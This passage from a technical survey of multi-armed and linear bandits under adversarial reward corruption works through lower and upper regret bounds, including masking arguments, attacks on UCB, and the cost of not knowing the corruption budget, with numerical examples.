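| Misses the change | altered rewards | −1,000 | +2,000 | +1,000 |
| Notices at once | altered rewards | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Misses the change | true rewards | +1,000 | +2,000 | +3,000 |
| Notices at once | true rewards | +1,000 | 0 | +1,000 |

If each outcome happens half the time, the pseudo-regret on the altered rewards is zero, even though the learner loses 1,000 in half of its runs. An algorithm can therefore satisfy the square-root bound on average and still have realized regret of order C∞ with constant probability. On the true rewards, the learner has no early gains to offset its losses, and its average regret is 2,000.

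With two arms, an algorithm can also achieve realized regret of order C∞ on the altered rewards, up to the usual logarithmic terms. Gupta and colleagues show that a high-probability bound on the true pseudo-regret also gives a bound on realized regret after adding a term for chance variation and a term of order at most C∞ for switching to the altered rewards. An algorithm with logarithmic clean regret therefore can't improve on the linear rate in every run, although it can on average.

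### Why the square root is necessary

When pseudo-regret is measured on the altered rewards, the adversary in Ito's lower bound narrows the gap between the arms without closing it. The learner would lose nothing by choosing the wrong arm if the gap were closed, and would soon find the best arm if the gap were left alone.

As with masking, the budget lasts for at least C∞/Δ rounds. Ito sets the narrowed gap at

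Δ′ = √(ΔK/C∞)

which is the hardest gap, up to constants, for a clean problem of C∞/Δ rounds. The learner's regret over those rounds is then at least that of the hardest clean problem of the same length, which is of order √(K·C∞/Δ).

With four arms, a gap of 0.1 and a budget of 10,000, the adversary uses about 9,400 units to narrow the gap to about 0.006 for the first 100,000 rounds. Ignoring constants, the loss is about 630, compared with about 40 if the adversary left the gap at 0.1. The constant in Ito's proof is 1/32, so the guaranteed loss is only about 20.

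The best arm stays the same throughout, unlike in the construction of Lykouris and colleagues. Gains in later rounds therefore can't offset the earlier losses, and the bound applies to pseudo-regret. It also holds regardless of how the algorithm performs on clean data. Ito measures the budget by changes to the mean rewards, so he doesn't have to control how much of it a random attack uses.

The argument requires a budget of at least K/Δ, since otherwise the "narrowed" gap would be wider than the original. It also requires at least C∞/Δ rounds, because in a shorter run the adversary can narrow the gap throughout, and the bound becomes √(KT). For bandits, Ito's lower bound is smaller than Zimmert and Seldin's upper bound by a factor involving log T. Ito conjectures that the upper bound is tight for algorithms that have low regret on every clean problem.

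For learning from expert advice, the orders match. Ito proves that Hedge, a standard algorithm that gives each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially with its past losses, has pseudo-regret of at most

33 + 100 log N/Δ + 10√(C∞ log N/Δ)

when its learning rate falls over time. His lower bound has the same form, with much smaller constants. With ten experts, a gap of 0.1 and a budget of 10,000, the upper bound is about 7,100 and the lower bound is about 2. They agree on how regret grows with the budget, but not on its actual size.

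### Linear bandits

In a linear bandit, playing one action also gives information about the others. A learner can sometimes identify the best action with little regret by playing an informative action a few times, even if the second-best is almost as good. The information-acquisition complexity c* is the regret this requires per unit of log T, and it can stay small as the smallest gap Δ goes to zero.

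This suggests that corruption might add only √(c*·C∞) to the regret. Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, show that it can add more. They construct a family of problems on a fixed, finite set of actions in which c* stays bounded while Δ becomes arbitrarily small. If C∞ is at least 1/Δ and T is at least 1/Δ², every algorithm has pseudo-regret on the altered rewards of at least

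(1/16)·min{√T, √(C∞/Δ)}

on some corrupted problem based on this family. As in Ito's proof, the corruption narrows the gap without changing the best action. With a budget of 10,000 and 100 million rounds, the bound is about 62 for a gap of 0.01 and 625 for a gap of 0.0001, although c* is of the same order in both.

Zhao and Tan also give an algorithm whose corruption term grows as √C∞ times Δ^(−129/256), compared with Δ^(−1/2) in the lower bound. For a gap Δ of 0.0001, the two differ by a factor of about 1.04, apart from factors that depend on the number of actions and features.

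The √C∞ rate doesn't hold for every linear bandit. If there are infinitely many actions, some can be arbitrarily close to the best one, and their gaps can shrink much faster than their distance from it. Zhao and Tan construct a fixed set of actions in the plane for which every algorithm has regret of order at least min{C∞^(4/3)/T^(1/3), T^(1/3)}. For a budget of about √T, this is C∞^(2/3). With a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, that is 100, compared with about 32 for √C∞. They recover the √C∞ rate, up to a logarithm, when every action's gap is at least proportional to its distance from the best action.

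The table gives the bounds up to constants, except where a constant appears.

| Regret notion | Bound | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-regret, true rewards | at least C∞ | Any algorithm; T at least C∞ |
| Realized regret, altered rewards | at least C∞, with constant probability | Two arms; clean pseudo-regret at most c·log T/Δ; some budget between T^ε and T^ε′ |
| Pseudo-regret, altered rewards | at most K log T/Δ + √(C∞K log T/Δ) | Tsallis-INF; budget unknown |
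| Pseudo-regret, altered rewards | at least √(C∞K/Δ) | Any bandit algorithm; at least four arms; C∞ ≥ K/Δ; T ≥ C∞/Δ |
| Pseudo-regret, altered rewards, linear bandits | at least (1/16)·min{√T, √(C∞/Δ)} | Zhao and Tan's finite-action family; C∞ ≥ 1/Δ; T ≥ 1/Δ² |

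## How many actions or dimensions multiply the cost

With two arms, an adversary can force a loss of the same order as its budget, whether or not it sees the learner's choice before altering the reward. With K arms, only an adversary that sees the choice first can force a loss of about K times its budget.

### Twenty arms and a budget of 100

Bogunovic and colleagues prove the larger bound with a noiseless example. Suppose there are 20 arms, and one of them, the winner, has a true reward of 1 while the other 19 have a true reward of 0. With a budget of 100, the adversary can change the winner's reward to 0 the first 100 times the learner plays it. The learner then observes only zeros until it plays the winner for the 101st time.

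After 1,000 rounds, at most ten arms can have been played 100 times or more. At least ten arms have been played fewer times, and the learner can't rule out any of them. If the winner is one of these, the learner has played it at most 99 times and lost at least 901.

The learner may choose arms at random, so the set of underplayed arms can differ from run to run. If we pick the winner at random before the game starts, it will be among the underplayed arms with probability at least 1/2. So for at least one choice of winner, the learner loses 901 or more in at least half of its runs. The proof stops after 1,000 rounds because half of the arms could still be the winner at that point. By round 1,999 some arm would still have fewer than 100 plays, but it could be a different arm in every run.

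A learner that knows the budget can come close to this. It plays each arm 101 times in turn and stops when it sees a 1, so its regret is at most 19 × 101 = 1,919. With two arms and the same budget, its regret is at most 101.

In the linear version of the example, there are d arms, each with d features. Each arm has a different feature set to 1 and the rest set to 0, so playing one arm gives no information about the others. The adversary can force regret of order dC, even when the learner knows C.

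Wang and colleagues get a lower bound of order KC for K independent arms from the example described earlier, in which the best arm gives a reward of only ε. With 20 arms, a budget of 100 and ε = 0.1, the adversary can hide the best arm's reward for 1,000 plays of that arm. After 10,000 rounds, the learner may have played it fewer than 1,000 times and lost at least 0.1 × 9,000 = 900 in reward.

With noisy rewards, the factor of K appears as the ratio of average regret to average corruption. In *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, the adversary makes the best of d arms look the same as the others for the entire run. Averaged over which arm is best, the learner plays the best arm in only 1/d of the rounds. The adversary corrupts the reward by the gap Δ in those rounds, for a total of about TΔ/d, and the learner loses Δ in all the others,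 for a total of nearly TΔ.

For example, with 20 arms, a million rounds and a gap of 0.0005, the adversary needs 25 units and the learner loses 475, both on average. By Markov's inequality, the attack exceeds a budget of 100 in at most a quarter of runs. Deducting 500 for each of those runs still leaves an average loss of at least 350.

### The price of checking every arm

Elimination with widened confidence intervals, which the section on masking described for two arms, matches this bound up to a constant factor. Tampering adds at most 8C to the regret for each inferior arm, so it adds at most 8(K − 1)C in total. Both bounds are of order KC, but with 20 arms and a budget of 100, the upper bound is 15,200, about 17 times the lower bound of about 900 from the noiseless example.

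Stopping the elimination early gives regret of order √(KT log T) + KC whatever the gaps are, which matches the lower bound of √(KT) + KC except for the logarithmic factor.

### Why an action-blind adversary can't force KC

Suppose an action-blind adversary has a budget of C∞ = 100 in the 20-arm example, and the learner draws an arm uniformly at random each round. The adversary doesn't know when the learner will draw the winner, so it must spend one unit every round to keep the winner hidden, and its budget runs out after 100 rounds. The learner loses 95 on average during those rounds. It then needs 20 draws on average to hit the winner, and loses another 19 in the process. The total loss is about 114, compared with up to 1,919 against the action-observing adversary.

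Only about five of the 100 units reach the learner, because it plays the winner in one round out of 20. C is therefore about 5, and KC is about 100, the same as C∞. The two budgets measure the same tampering here but differ by a factor of about K.

This attack only hides the winner, and an adversary could also plant false rewards on other arms. The previous section's results on Exp3 cover every such attack. Its regret on the altered rewards is of order √(KT log K), and the conversion to true rewards adds at most 2C∞, so the total is of order

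√(KT log K) + C∞

so the number of arms multiplies only the clean-data part. With 20 arms and a million rounds, the clean-data part is about 7,700 and a budget of 100 adds at most 200. Two-armed masking already forces a loss of order C∞, so this rate is the best possible.

The papers disagree about who first obtained a rate without the extra factor of K. Di and Gu give the corruption term of the 2019 algorithm by Gupta, Koren and Talwar as K times the budget, while Wang and colleagues include the factor of K in one place and omit it in another. The conversion above doesn't depend on that algorithm.

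### Features that actions share

When actions share features, the learner can estimate an action's reward without playing it. In a linear bandit, the extra regret from corruption therefore depends on the number of features d, not on the number of actions, which can be in the thousands. But corrupting one action's rewards also distorts the estimates for other actions.

This distortion is easy to calculate for the algorithm that Liu and colleagues propose. The algorithm runs in phases that double in length. In each phase, it draws every action from a fixed distribution p over the actions it hasn't yet eliminated, then estimates the unknown weights by least squares. Let G be the average of aaᵀ when a is drawn from p. In a phase of m rounds, adding one unit to the reward of action a in one round changes the estimated reward of action b by bᵀG⁻¹a/m. We can call |bᵀG⁻¹a| the leverage of a on b.

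The algorithm chooses p so that bᵀG⁻¹b is at most d for every remaining action, which is always possible. Two bounds follow from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

- The leverage of any action on any other is at most d.
- The average leverage on b, over the random draw of a, is at most √(bᵀG⁻¹b), which is at most √d.

An action-observing adversary can save its corruption for the actions with the highest leverage, so it can shift an estimate by up to dC/m. An action-blind adversary has to choose its corruption before the action is drawn, so each unit of corruption has only the average leverage on average, and the shift is at most √d·C∞/m.

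The algorithm widens its elimination threshold by 2Z/m, where Z is dC or √d·C∞, depending on the adversary. Actions that survive a phase are then within order Z/m of the best, apart from noise. The next phase has 2m rounds, so it costs order Z, and there are about log T phases. Liu and colleagues prove that with high probability the regret is at most of order

d√(T log T) + Z log T

Here are the leverages for two sets of actions in 64 dimensions, with the distribution p uniform over each set. One set contains the 64 actions that each have a single feature. The other contains 2,112 actions, in 33 groups of 64 perpendicular unit vectors. Any two vectors from different groups have an inner product of 1/8 or −1/8.

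| Actions | Largest leverage | Average leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 64 actions with one feature each | 64 | 1 |
| 2,112 overlapping actions | 64 | 7.8 |

With one feature per action, the average leverage is 1, which is why an action-blind adversary can harm a learner with K independent arms by only order C∞. With the overlapping actions, the average leverage is close to its maximum of √64 = 8.

### Forcing the square root

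The overlapping actions also give a lower bound. Suppose one of the 2,112 actions is the winner and the unknown weights equal its features. The winner then has reward 1, and every other action has reward 0, 1/8 or −1/8. These small rewards would soon lead the learner to the winner, so the adversary shifts them all to 0 and leaves the winner's reward unchanged. No reward changes by more than 1/8, so a budget of C∞ = 100 lasts 800 rounds.

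During those rounds, the learner can find the winning action only by trying it. Even if it tries a different action every round, it has less than a 40% chance of finding the right one in 800 rounds, and each failed try adds at least 7/8 to its loss. Its total loss averages at least 560, more than five times the budget.

Larger action sets make the search longer. In d dimensions, k random unit vectors typically have inner products of at most √(log k/d), up to a constant. The adversary can therefore hide the best action by using about √(log k/d) of its budget per round, while the learner loses about 1 per round. Once k is larger than the number of rounds the adversary can mask, it can force a loss of about √(d/log k) times the budget, which is √d·C∞ ignoring the logarithm. Liu and colleagues attribute this lower bound to a 2020 paper by Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz on slightly misspecified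 linear models.

The adversary here doesn't react to the learner. It applies the same shifts in every round, so the learner faces the same loss as one whose linear model is inaccurate. Results on model error therefore carry over to corruption.

### Learners that don't randomize

A learner with predictable choices loses this advantage. If the learner in the 20-arm example plays the arms in rotation, the adversary needs only one unit of corruption every 20 rounds. A budget of C∞ = 100 then hides the best arm for 2,000 rounds, and the learner loses 1,900.

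Liu and colleagues prove that any deterministic algorithm for linear bandits can have regret of order d√T + dC∞. This rules out a corruption term of √d·C∞ for several earlier algorithms. For example, the phased elimination algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues fixes how many times to play each action in a phase, and if it plays them in a set order, the adversary can predict the action in every round. Liu and colleagues' algorithm is similar but draws each action independently from a distribution p, which is enough to achieve √d·C∞.

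### Model error as a kind of corruption

If a linear model is wrong by up to ε in every round, the error counts as corruption with a budget of C∞ = εT. The resulting loss is of order √d·εT, so the average loss per round doesn't shrink to zero as T grows. With 64 dimensions and an error of 0.01, it is at least about 0.08 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The algorithm of He and colleagues, built for an adversary that observes the actions, gives a weaker guarantee than necessary in this case. With a budget of εT, it guarantees only dεT regret, or 0.64 per round in the same example. An algorithm by Lattimore and Szepesvári designed for model error attains the √d rate.

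The reverse substitution has its own cost, because model error spreads evenly over the rounds and an adversary can concentrate its budget. Liu and colleagues compare several ways to add up corruption. Write εₜ for the change in round t. Three of their measures, applied to an adversary that spends its budget without looking at the action, are the following:

| Measure | 100 rounds changed by 1 | One million rounds changed by 0.0001 |
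|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes, C∞ | 100 | 100 |
| √(T × sum of squared changes) | 10,000 | 100 |
| T × largest change | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Both columns describe a run of a million rounds. The measures agree for evenly spread changes, so the lower bound for model error is also a lower bound in terms of C∞, but they differ by a factor of up to 10,000 for concentrated changes. Before Liu and colleagues' work, the algorithms with a √d factor had guarantees in terms of the larger measures, and a guarantee of √d times 1,000,000 is useless in a million rounds.

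### When the available actions change each round

The elimination algorithms need to play the same action many times. A website that faces a different visitor each round can't do this, because the features of its options keep changing. For this contextual case, He et al. give an algorithm called CW-OFUL, which has regret of order d√T + dC when the corruption budget C is known.

It builds on OFUL, a standard method that estimates the weights by regression and plays the action whose reward could plausibly be highest. OFUL computes an uncertainty u for each action, which is large when the learner has little data on similar actions. Changing the reward of an action moves the estimate by an amount proportional to that action's u. Earlier analyses used the largest possible u for every corrupted round, which widened the confidence region by order C and added regret of order C√T. For a budget C of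 100 and T of one million rounds, C√T is 100,000.

CW-OFUL gives each observation a weight of min(1, α/u) in the regression:

1. A unit of tampering now moves the estimate by at most order α, so the full budget moves it by at most αC.
2. Setting α to about √d/C makes this √d, which is the same as the error from ordinary noise.
3. In a round with a reduced weight w, the learner loses up to order √d·u. Since w = α/u, u equals wu²/α.
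4. The sum of wu² over all rounds is at most of order d log T, a standard fact about regression. The rounds with reduced weights therefore cost at most √d × d/α = dC, up to the logarithm.

With 20 features and a corruption budget of 100, dC is 2,000. The algorithm limits the influence of any observation that could do a lot of damage, so it doesn't need to identify which rewards are corrupted.

This also improved the known result for fixed action sets. The algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues has a corruption term of order d^(3/2)·C log T. It plays every action in its design a minimum number of times, which limits the shift in any one action's average to about dC/m, and combining those averages into one estimate adds a factor of √d. Bogunovic and colleagues expected that the power of d could be lowered. The constants in their proof are large. With 20 features, a budget of 100 and a million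 rounds, their bound on the loss from corruption is above a billion, although no learner can lose more than two million in their setting. The bound describes how the loss grows, but it limits the loss only in much longer runs.

### Rewards that drift as well

In an adversarial linear bandit, the unknown weights can change arbitrarily from round to round, and the learner competes with the best fixed action in hindsight. If an adversary also corrupts the observed rewards, these corruptions, unlike changes to the weights, need not be linear in the features and can depend on the action the learner has just drawn.

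Liu and colleagues gave the first bounds for this problem. Against an action-blind adversary, their bound is d√T + √d·C∞, which matches the case of fixed weights. Against an adversary that observes the actions, their bound is √(d³T) + dC, whose clean-data term is a factor of √d larger than necessary. The difficulty is the importance weighting of rarely played actions described earlier.

Di and Gu removed the extra factor in 2026. Their algorithm assigns each action a radius, which replaces the inverse of the action's probability as the limit on how much a corrupted reward can affect the estimates. The radii never decrease, and the algorithm adjusts its probabilities along with them to cancel the remaining bias. With a known budget and K actions, the regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithms. With 20 features, 100 actions and a million rounds, the clean-data term is about 9,600,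 compared with 89,000 for √(d³T).

For infinite action sets, Di and Gu obtain d√T + dC by replacing the set with a fine grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, so the algorithm is infeasible in high dimensions. Finding an efficient algorithm with the same rate is still an open problem.

### Rewards that are rarely 1

Click rates are usually modelled with a logistic curve instead of a straight line. This is an example of a generalized linear bandit, where the mean reward is an increasing function of a weighted sum of features. Where the curve is nearly flat, a change in the weighted sum barely changes the mean reward. κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the curve over the allowed range, so it is large when some actions have click rates close to 0 or 1.

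*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* proves a lower bound of order dC for this class and an upper bound with a corruption term of order d(1 + κ)C. It also gives an example in which its algorithm actually loses on the order of κC.

One arm gives a 1 half the time. The worse arm gives a 1 with probability about 1/κ, and the adversary erases those 1s. If the weighted sum for the worse arm is −5, it gives a 1 about once in 150 plays, and κ is also about 150. A budget of 100 is then enough to erase the 1s from about 15,000 plays of the worse arm. The learner loses an average of 0.49 on each of those plays, or about 7,400 in total.

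Erasing a bad arm's rewards makes that arm more attractive to the algorithm. The zeros lower the arm's estimate, and because the curve is very flat at low estimates, the algorithm treats each further zero as almost no information. Its uncertainty about the arm stays large, and since it plays whichever arm could plausibly be best, it keeps playing the bad one.

Other algorithms might detect a long run of zeros and drop the arm, so the example doesn't prove a lower bound for every learner. No one knows whether any algorithm can reduce the corruption term to dC.

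### Where the bounds match

The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors. In the rows for generalized linear bandits, it shows only the corruption term.

| Setting | Budget | Every algorithm can lose at least | Best guarantee | Source of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K independent arms | C | √(KT) + KC | √(KT) + KC | Wang and colleagues |
| K independent arms | C∞ | √(KT) + C∞ | √(KT) + C∞ | Exp3, after conversion |
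| Linear, fixed actions | C | d√T + dC | d√T + dC | He and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Linear, fixed actions | C∞ | d√T + √d·C∞ | d√T + √d·C∞ | Liu and colleagues |
| Linear, changing actions | C | d√T + dC | d√T + dC | He and colleagues |
| Linear, changing weights | C | d√T + dC | d√T + dC | Di and Gu |
| Linear, changing weights | C∞ | d√T + √d·C∞ | d√T + √d·C∞ | Liu and colleagues |
| Generalized linear | C | dC | d(1 + κ)C | *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* |

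All of these algorithms except Exp3 have to know the budget, and a later section covers what happens when they don't.

For linear bandits with changing actions, the table has no row for C∞. CW-OFUL is deterministic, so it can't improve on dC∞ in this setting. The other contextual algorithms that Liu and colleagues list have a factor of √d, but it multiplies the square-root measure from the table on model error, and that measure can be far larger than C∞.

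Kernelised bandits replace the weighted sum with a smooth function of the features and include linear bandits as a special case. Bogunovic and colleagues report that the first corruption-tolerant algorithm for kernelised bandits, from 2020, had a regret in which the budget C multiplied the clean-data term even when the learner knew C. It was an open question at the time whether the two could be added instead, and Bogunovic and colleagues answered it only for the linear case.

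## Why low regret on clean data makes a learner cheap to mislead

By the masking bound, an adversary can make any learner lose an amount proportional to the adversary's budget, and an algorithm that knows the budget can keep its loss close to that. An algorithm that doesn't know the budget can do far worse. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that if such an algorithm guarantees regret of at most R₀ on clean data, an adversary that observes its actions can make its regret grow in proportion to T with a budget of 2R₀, so a smaller R₀ means a smaller budget is enough.

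### The two-arm proof

The theorem assumes that R₀ is at most T/16, and its proof uses two noiseless worlds. Arm A always gives a reward of 1/4. Arm B gives 1/8 in the A-world and 3/8 in the B-world, so pulling the wrong arm adds 1/8 to the regret each round in either world.

1. In the A-world, nobody tampers. Each play of B adds 1/8 to the regret, and the total is at most R₀, so the learner plays B at most 8R₀ times.
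2. In the B-world, the adversary changes B's reward from 3/8 to 1/8 whenever the learner plays B. Each change uses 1/4 of a unit of budget.
3. The learner now observes the same rewards as in the A-world, so it makes the same choices and plays B at most 8R₀ times. Hiding B costs at most 8R₀ × 1/4 = 2R₀, and the budget never runs out.
4. The learner therefore plays A, the worse arm in this world, at least T − 8R₀ times. That is at least T/2 rounds, with a total loss of at least T/16.

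With a million rounds and R₀ = 1,500, slightly above the √(KT) benchmark of 1,410, the adversary needs a budget of 3,000. The learner plays B at most 12,000 times, so its regret is at least 988,000/8 = 123,500.

The adversary needs to use its corruption budget only when the learner plays B, which is also the only way the learner can discover the tampering. Because B looks worse, a learner with low regret on clean data soon stops playing it. From then on the adversary uses almost no more of its budget, while the learner loses 1/8 in nearly every round. In the masking argument, by contrast, the adversary must keep using its budget for as long as the learner hasn't detected the tampering, so the budget limits the loss.

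The factor of 2 comes from the choice of rewards. Suppose B is worse than A by Δ in the A-world and better by Δ′ in the B-world. In the A-world, the learner plays B at most R₀/Δ times. To make the B-world look like the A-world, the adversary lowers B's reward by Δ + Δ′ each time the learner plays it, so total corruption of R₀(1 + Δ′/Δ) is enough. If A's reward is 0.5 and B's is 0 in the A-world and 0.6 in the B-world, this total is 1.2R₀. With R₀ = 1,500, total corruption of 1,800 then forces a loss of at least 99,700 over a million rounds.

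R₀ can also overstate the corruption needed, because the adversary corrupts rewards only when the learner plays B. If the learner's regret in the A-world is 100 rather than 1,500, it has played B 800 times, and the adversary needs only 200 units of corruption.

The printed proof has a small flaw. It gives arm B different features in the two worlds, and a learner in a linear bandit can see the features, so it could tell the worlds apart. He et al. avoid this by keeping the features fixed and changing only the unknown weights, which gives the same rewards.

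### With more arms, a smaller budget is enough

He and colleagues extend the result to d dimensions, where a budget of order R₀/d is enough. They use d arms, each with its own feature, so the arms are in effect independent. In the clean world, the reward is 1/4 for one arm and 1/8 for each of the others. The guarantee limits the total plays of the inferior arms to 8R₀ on average, so the learner plays at least one of them at most 8R₀/(d − 1) times on average, and the adversary has to hide only that arm.

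With 21 arms, a million rounds and R₀ = 5,000, the learner plays the 20 inferior arms at most 40,000 times in total on average, so it plays at least one of them at most 2,000 times on average. Suppose that arm's true reward is 3/8, but the adversary shows 1/8 instead. By Markov's inequality, the learner plays the arm fewer than 4,000 times in at least half of its runs. Corrupting that many plays takes a budget of 1,000, or 4R₀/(d − 1), and in those runs the learner loses at least 124,500. The two-arm theorem would require a budget of 10,000 for the same R₀.

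The learner can't fix this by dividing its exploration more evenly, because an even division gives each arm 2,000 plays and any other division leaves some arm with fewer.

The order R₀/d can't be lowered for linear bandits in general. Tampering adds about dC to the regret of an algorithm that knows the budget C, and this reaches R₀ when C is R₀/d. He et al. show that their weighted-regression algorithm CW-OFUL, run as if the budget were R₀/d, keeps its regret at order R₀, up to logarithmic factors, for any actual budget up to that size. This holds for any R₀ of at least order d√T, the lowest clean regret that any algorithm can guarantee.

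### How knowing the budget helps

The proof depends on the learner making the same choices in both worlds. A learner that is told the budget can behave differently from the start, because the budget is 0 in the A-world and 3,000 in the B-world.

The elimination algorithm with widened confidence intervals, from the section on masking, shows how much this matters. The figures below are for the two-arm example with a million rounds and δ = 1%. The rewards have no noise, but the algorithm still allows for noise.

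| Budget the algorithm allows for | Plays of B before it drops B in the A-world | Loss in the A-world, no tampering | Loss in the B-world, adversary's budget 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,100 | 630 | 124,400 |
| 3,000 | 66,300 | 8,300 | 11,700 |

The version that allows for no tampering drops B after 5,100 plays, and in the B-world the adversary uses only about 1,270 units to cause this. The version that allows for 3,000 units is still playing both arms when the adversary's budget runs out, after 12,000 plays of B. This version then observes B's true reward of 3/8 and drops A after about 93,800 plays of each arm.

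This protection raises the loss on clean data from 630 to 8,300. Some increase is unavoidable. The adversary can make a B with mean reward 3/8 look like a B with mean reward 1/8 for 12,000 plays, so to be safe against 3,000 units of corruption, a learner has to play B more than 12,000 times in the A-world. It therefore loses at least 1,500 there, which is half the corruption budget.

The theorem still applies to the protected algorithm if the adversary's corruption budget is larger than the algorithm allows for. The algorithm's regret in the A-world is 8,300, and hiding B for 66,300 plays takes twice that much corruption, about 16,600, which is enough to make the algorithm drop B for good. Wang and colleagues call this a "robust-or-not" separation, in which an algorithm is safe up to the budget it was given and may have linear regret beyond it.

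An algorithm that isn't given the corruption budget can still gain some protection by incurring more regret on clean data. The next section covers which combinations of protection and clean-data regret are possible.

### Which other assumptions matter

The adversary must know which arm the learner is playing. As in the click-fraud example, an action-blind adversary would have to corrupt the best arm in every round to keep it hidden. Here that takes 250,000 units of corruption, compared with at most 3,000 for an adversary that sees the action. With C∞ = 3,000, an action-blind adversary can hide B for only 12,000 rounds, and a learner that occasionally plays B at random will later observe its true reward. Tsallis-INF, described in the section on altered rewards, isn't given the budget, yet its regret on the true rewards is only of order log T/Δ + C∞.

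Randomization is essential here too, because even an action-blind adversary can predict a deterministic learner's choices. The theorem applies to deterministic learners with C∞ in place of C.

The proof uses the clean guarantee only in the A-world, where it limits how often the learner plays B. In the B-world, the guarantee implies that the tampering caused the loss, since the learner would have lost at most R₀ on clean data. A learner that always plays B is immune to this attack, but it loses T/8 in the A-world and so has no useful clean guarantee.

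The learner must also be able to neglect an arm. The greedy algorithm from the section on masking can't do this when visitors vary enough, so it tolerates tampering without knowing the corruption budget.

### What it costs to mislead standard algorithms

Many standard algorithms have clean regret that grows only as log T when the gaps are fixed, so the theorem suggests that a budget of order log T is enough to mislead them. Jun and colleagues (2018) and Liu and Shroff (2019) had published attacks of this kind before the theorem. In the 2018 attack, as Bogunovic and colleagues describe it, the adversary picks a target arm and lowers the reward of every other arm until it looks slightly worse than the target.

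Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) analyze a simpler attack in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*. The adversary changes the reward to 0 whenever the learner plays an arm other than the target. It needs to know which arm the learner played, but not any of the mean rewards.

The corrupted rewards look like those of a clean problem in which the target has its true mean μ and every other arm has mean 0. If the algorithm's clean regret is of order log T/Δ per inferior arm, its regret in this apparent problem is of order log T/μ per arm. Each play of another arm adds μ to that regret, so the learner plays each of them on the order of log T/μ² times. The adversary therefore alters on the order of (K − 1)·log T/μ² rewards, and the learner plays the target in nearly all the remaining rounds. As in the two-arm proof, the learner's low regret in the apparent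 problem limits how much corruption the adversary needs.

The two advertisements from the first section show the size of the effect. Suppose the website uses UCB (Upper Confidence Bound), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and plays the arm with the highest total. In the version that Rangi and colleagues study, the bonus after n plays is √(8 log t/n) in round t. The fraudster erases every click on ad A, which has a true click rate of 5%, to promote ad B, which has a rate of 3%. A rough calculation that ignores chance variation in the averages gives:

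| Visitors | Displays of A | Clicks erased | Clicks the website loses by showing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 66,000 | 3,300 | 18,700 |
| 10 million | 114,000 | 5,700 | 197,700 |

With ten times as many visitors, the loss is more than ten times as large, but the fraudster has to erase only about 1.7 times as many clicks. Without tampering, the same algorithm would lose about 2,300 clicks over a million visitors, so the fraudster's budget is close to this clean regret.

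Setting A's clicks to zero is easy to notice, so Rangi and colleagues also analyze an attack that lowers each better arm's reward by about twice its advantage over the target. In the example, A then appears to have a 1% click rate. The apparent gap between A and B is smaller than if A had no clicks, so UCB takes longer to settle on B. It shows A about 114,000 times over a million visitors, and the fraudster has to erase about 4,600 clicks instead of 3,300.

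### Whether a smaller budget could work

These attacks show that a budget of order log T is enough. Rangi and colleagues prove that UCB can't be misled with much less. If the total tampering is at most (log T)^(1−ε) for some fixed ε between 0 and 1, UCB's regret grows more slowly than T, whatever the adversary does.

The proof uses the fact that, for large enough t, UCB has played every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t. This holds for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, including one chosen by an adversary, because the bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing with log t until UCB tries the arm again. With two arms, the bound applies from about round 13,000, and after a million rounds it guarantees at least 13 plays of each arm.

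So few plays are enough because the bonus is large when n is small. Tampering that totals C lowers an arm's average by at most C/n, while the bonus is √(8 log t/n). When n is at least log(t/2), the bonus exceeds C/n once log t is somewhat larger than C. From then on, tampering alone can't keep the best arm's average plus bonus below its true mean, and UCB returns to that arm. The time this takes grows exponentially with C, so a budget well below log T delays UCB for only a small part of the run, while a budget of order log T can mislead it until the end.

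The upper and lower bounds match only in how the budget grows with T. In the ad example, log T is about 14, but the attack erases 3,300 clicks because that number also depends on 1/μ² and on the constant in UCB's bonus. The bounds don't determine whether a better attack could succeed by erasing, say, 500. The lower bound also applies only to UCB, whereas the attack works against any algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean data.

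Bogunovic and colleagues tested several attacks on a linear bandit with 50 arms and five features, using 40,000 rounds and a budget of 150. They compared their own elimination algorithm for unknown budgets with LinUCB (the linear version of UCB) and Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best given the data so far. Averaged over ten runs, all the algorithms had similar regret by the end. But in the two worst runs, the regret of LinUCB and Thompson sampling was still growing linearly, while the elimination algorithm's regret had leveled off. The pattern was similar in the worst four of 40 runs.

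The attack succeeded in only some of the runs, so a budget of 150 wasn't enough to mislead these algorithms reliably. The robust algorithm also used smaller constants than its proof requires, so the experiment doesn't test the guarantee.

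## What it costs not to know the budget

An algorithm that isn't given the budget needs one guarantee that covers every budget, including zero. By the theorem in the previous section, if an algorithm has regret R₀ without tampering, an adversary that observes its actions can force a loss proportional to T with a budget of order R₀. Wang and colleagues use this to work out which guarantees are possible.

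### The frontier

Suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of order T^α + C^β for every budget C. Then α is at least 1/2, because every algorithm has worst-case regret of order √T or more even without corruption. It is also below 1, because a guarantee of order T would be trivial.

1. With C = 0, the guarantee gives a clean regret of order T^α.
2. An action-observing adversary with a budget of order T^α can therefore force a loss of order T.
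3. At C = T^α, the guarantee allows a loss of order T^α + T^(αβ). This has to be at least of order T, so αβ ≥ 1, which means β ≥ 1/α.

For a guarantee of the form T^α·C^β, with C at least 1, substituting C = T^α gives T^(α + αβ). The exponent α + αβ must be at least 1, so β ≥ 1/α − 1.

With α = 1/2, the best possible guarantees of these forms are √T + C² and C√T. With α = 3/4, they are T^(3/4) + C^(4/3) and T^(3/4)·C^(1/3). Wang and colleagues also rule out any guarantee that adds a power of C to a power of log T, because a budget the size of the clean regret, here a power of log T, would force regret of order T.

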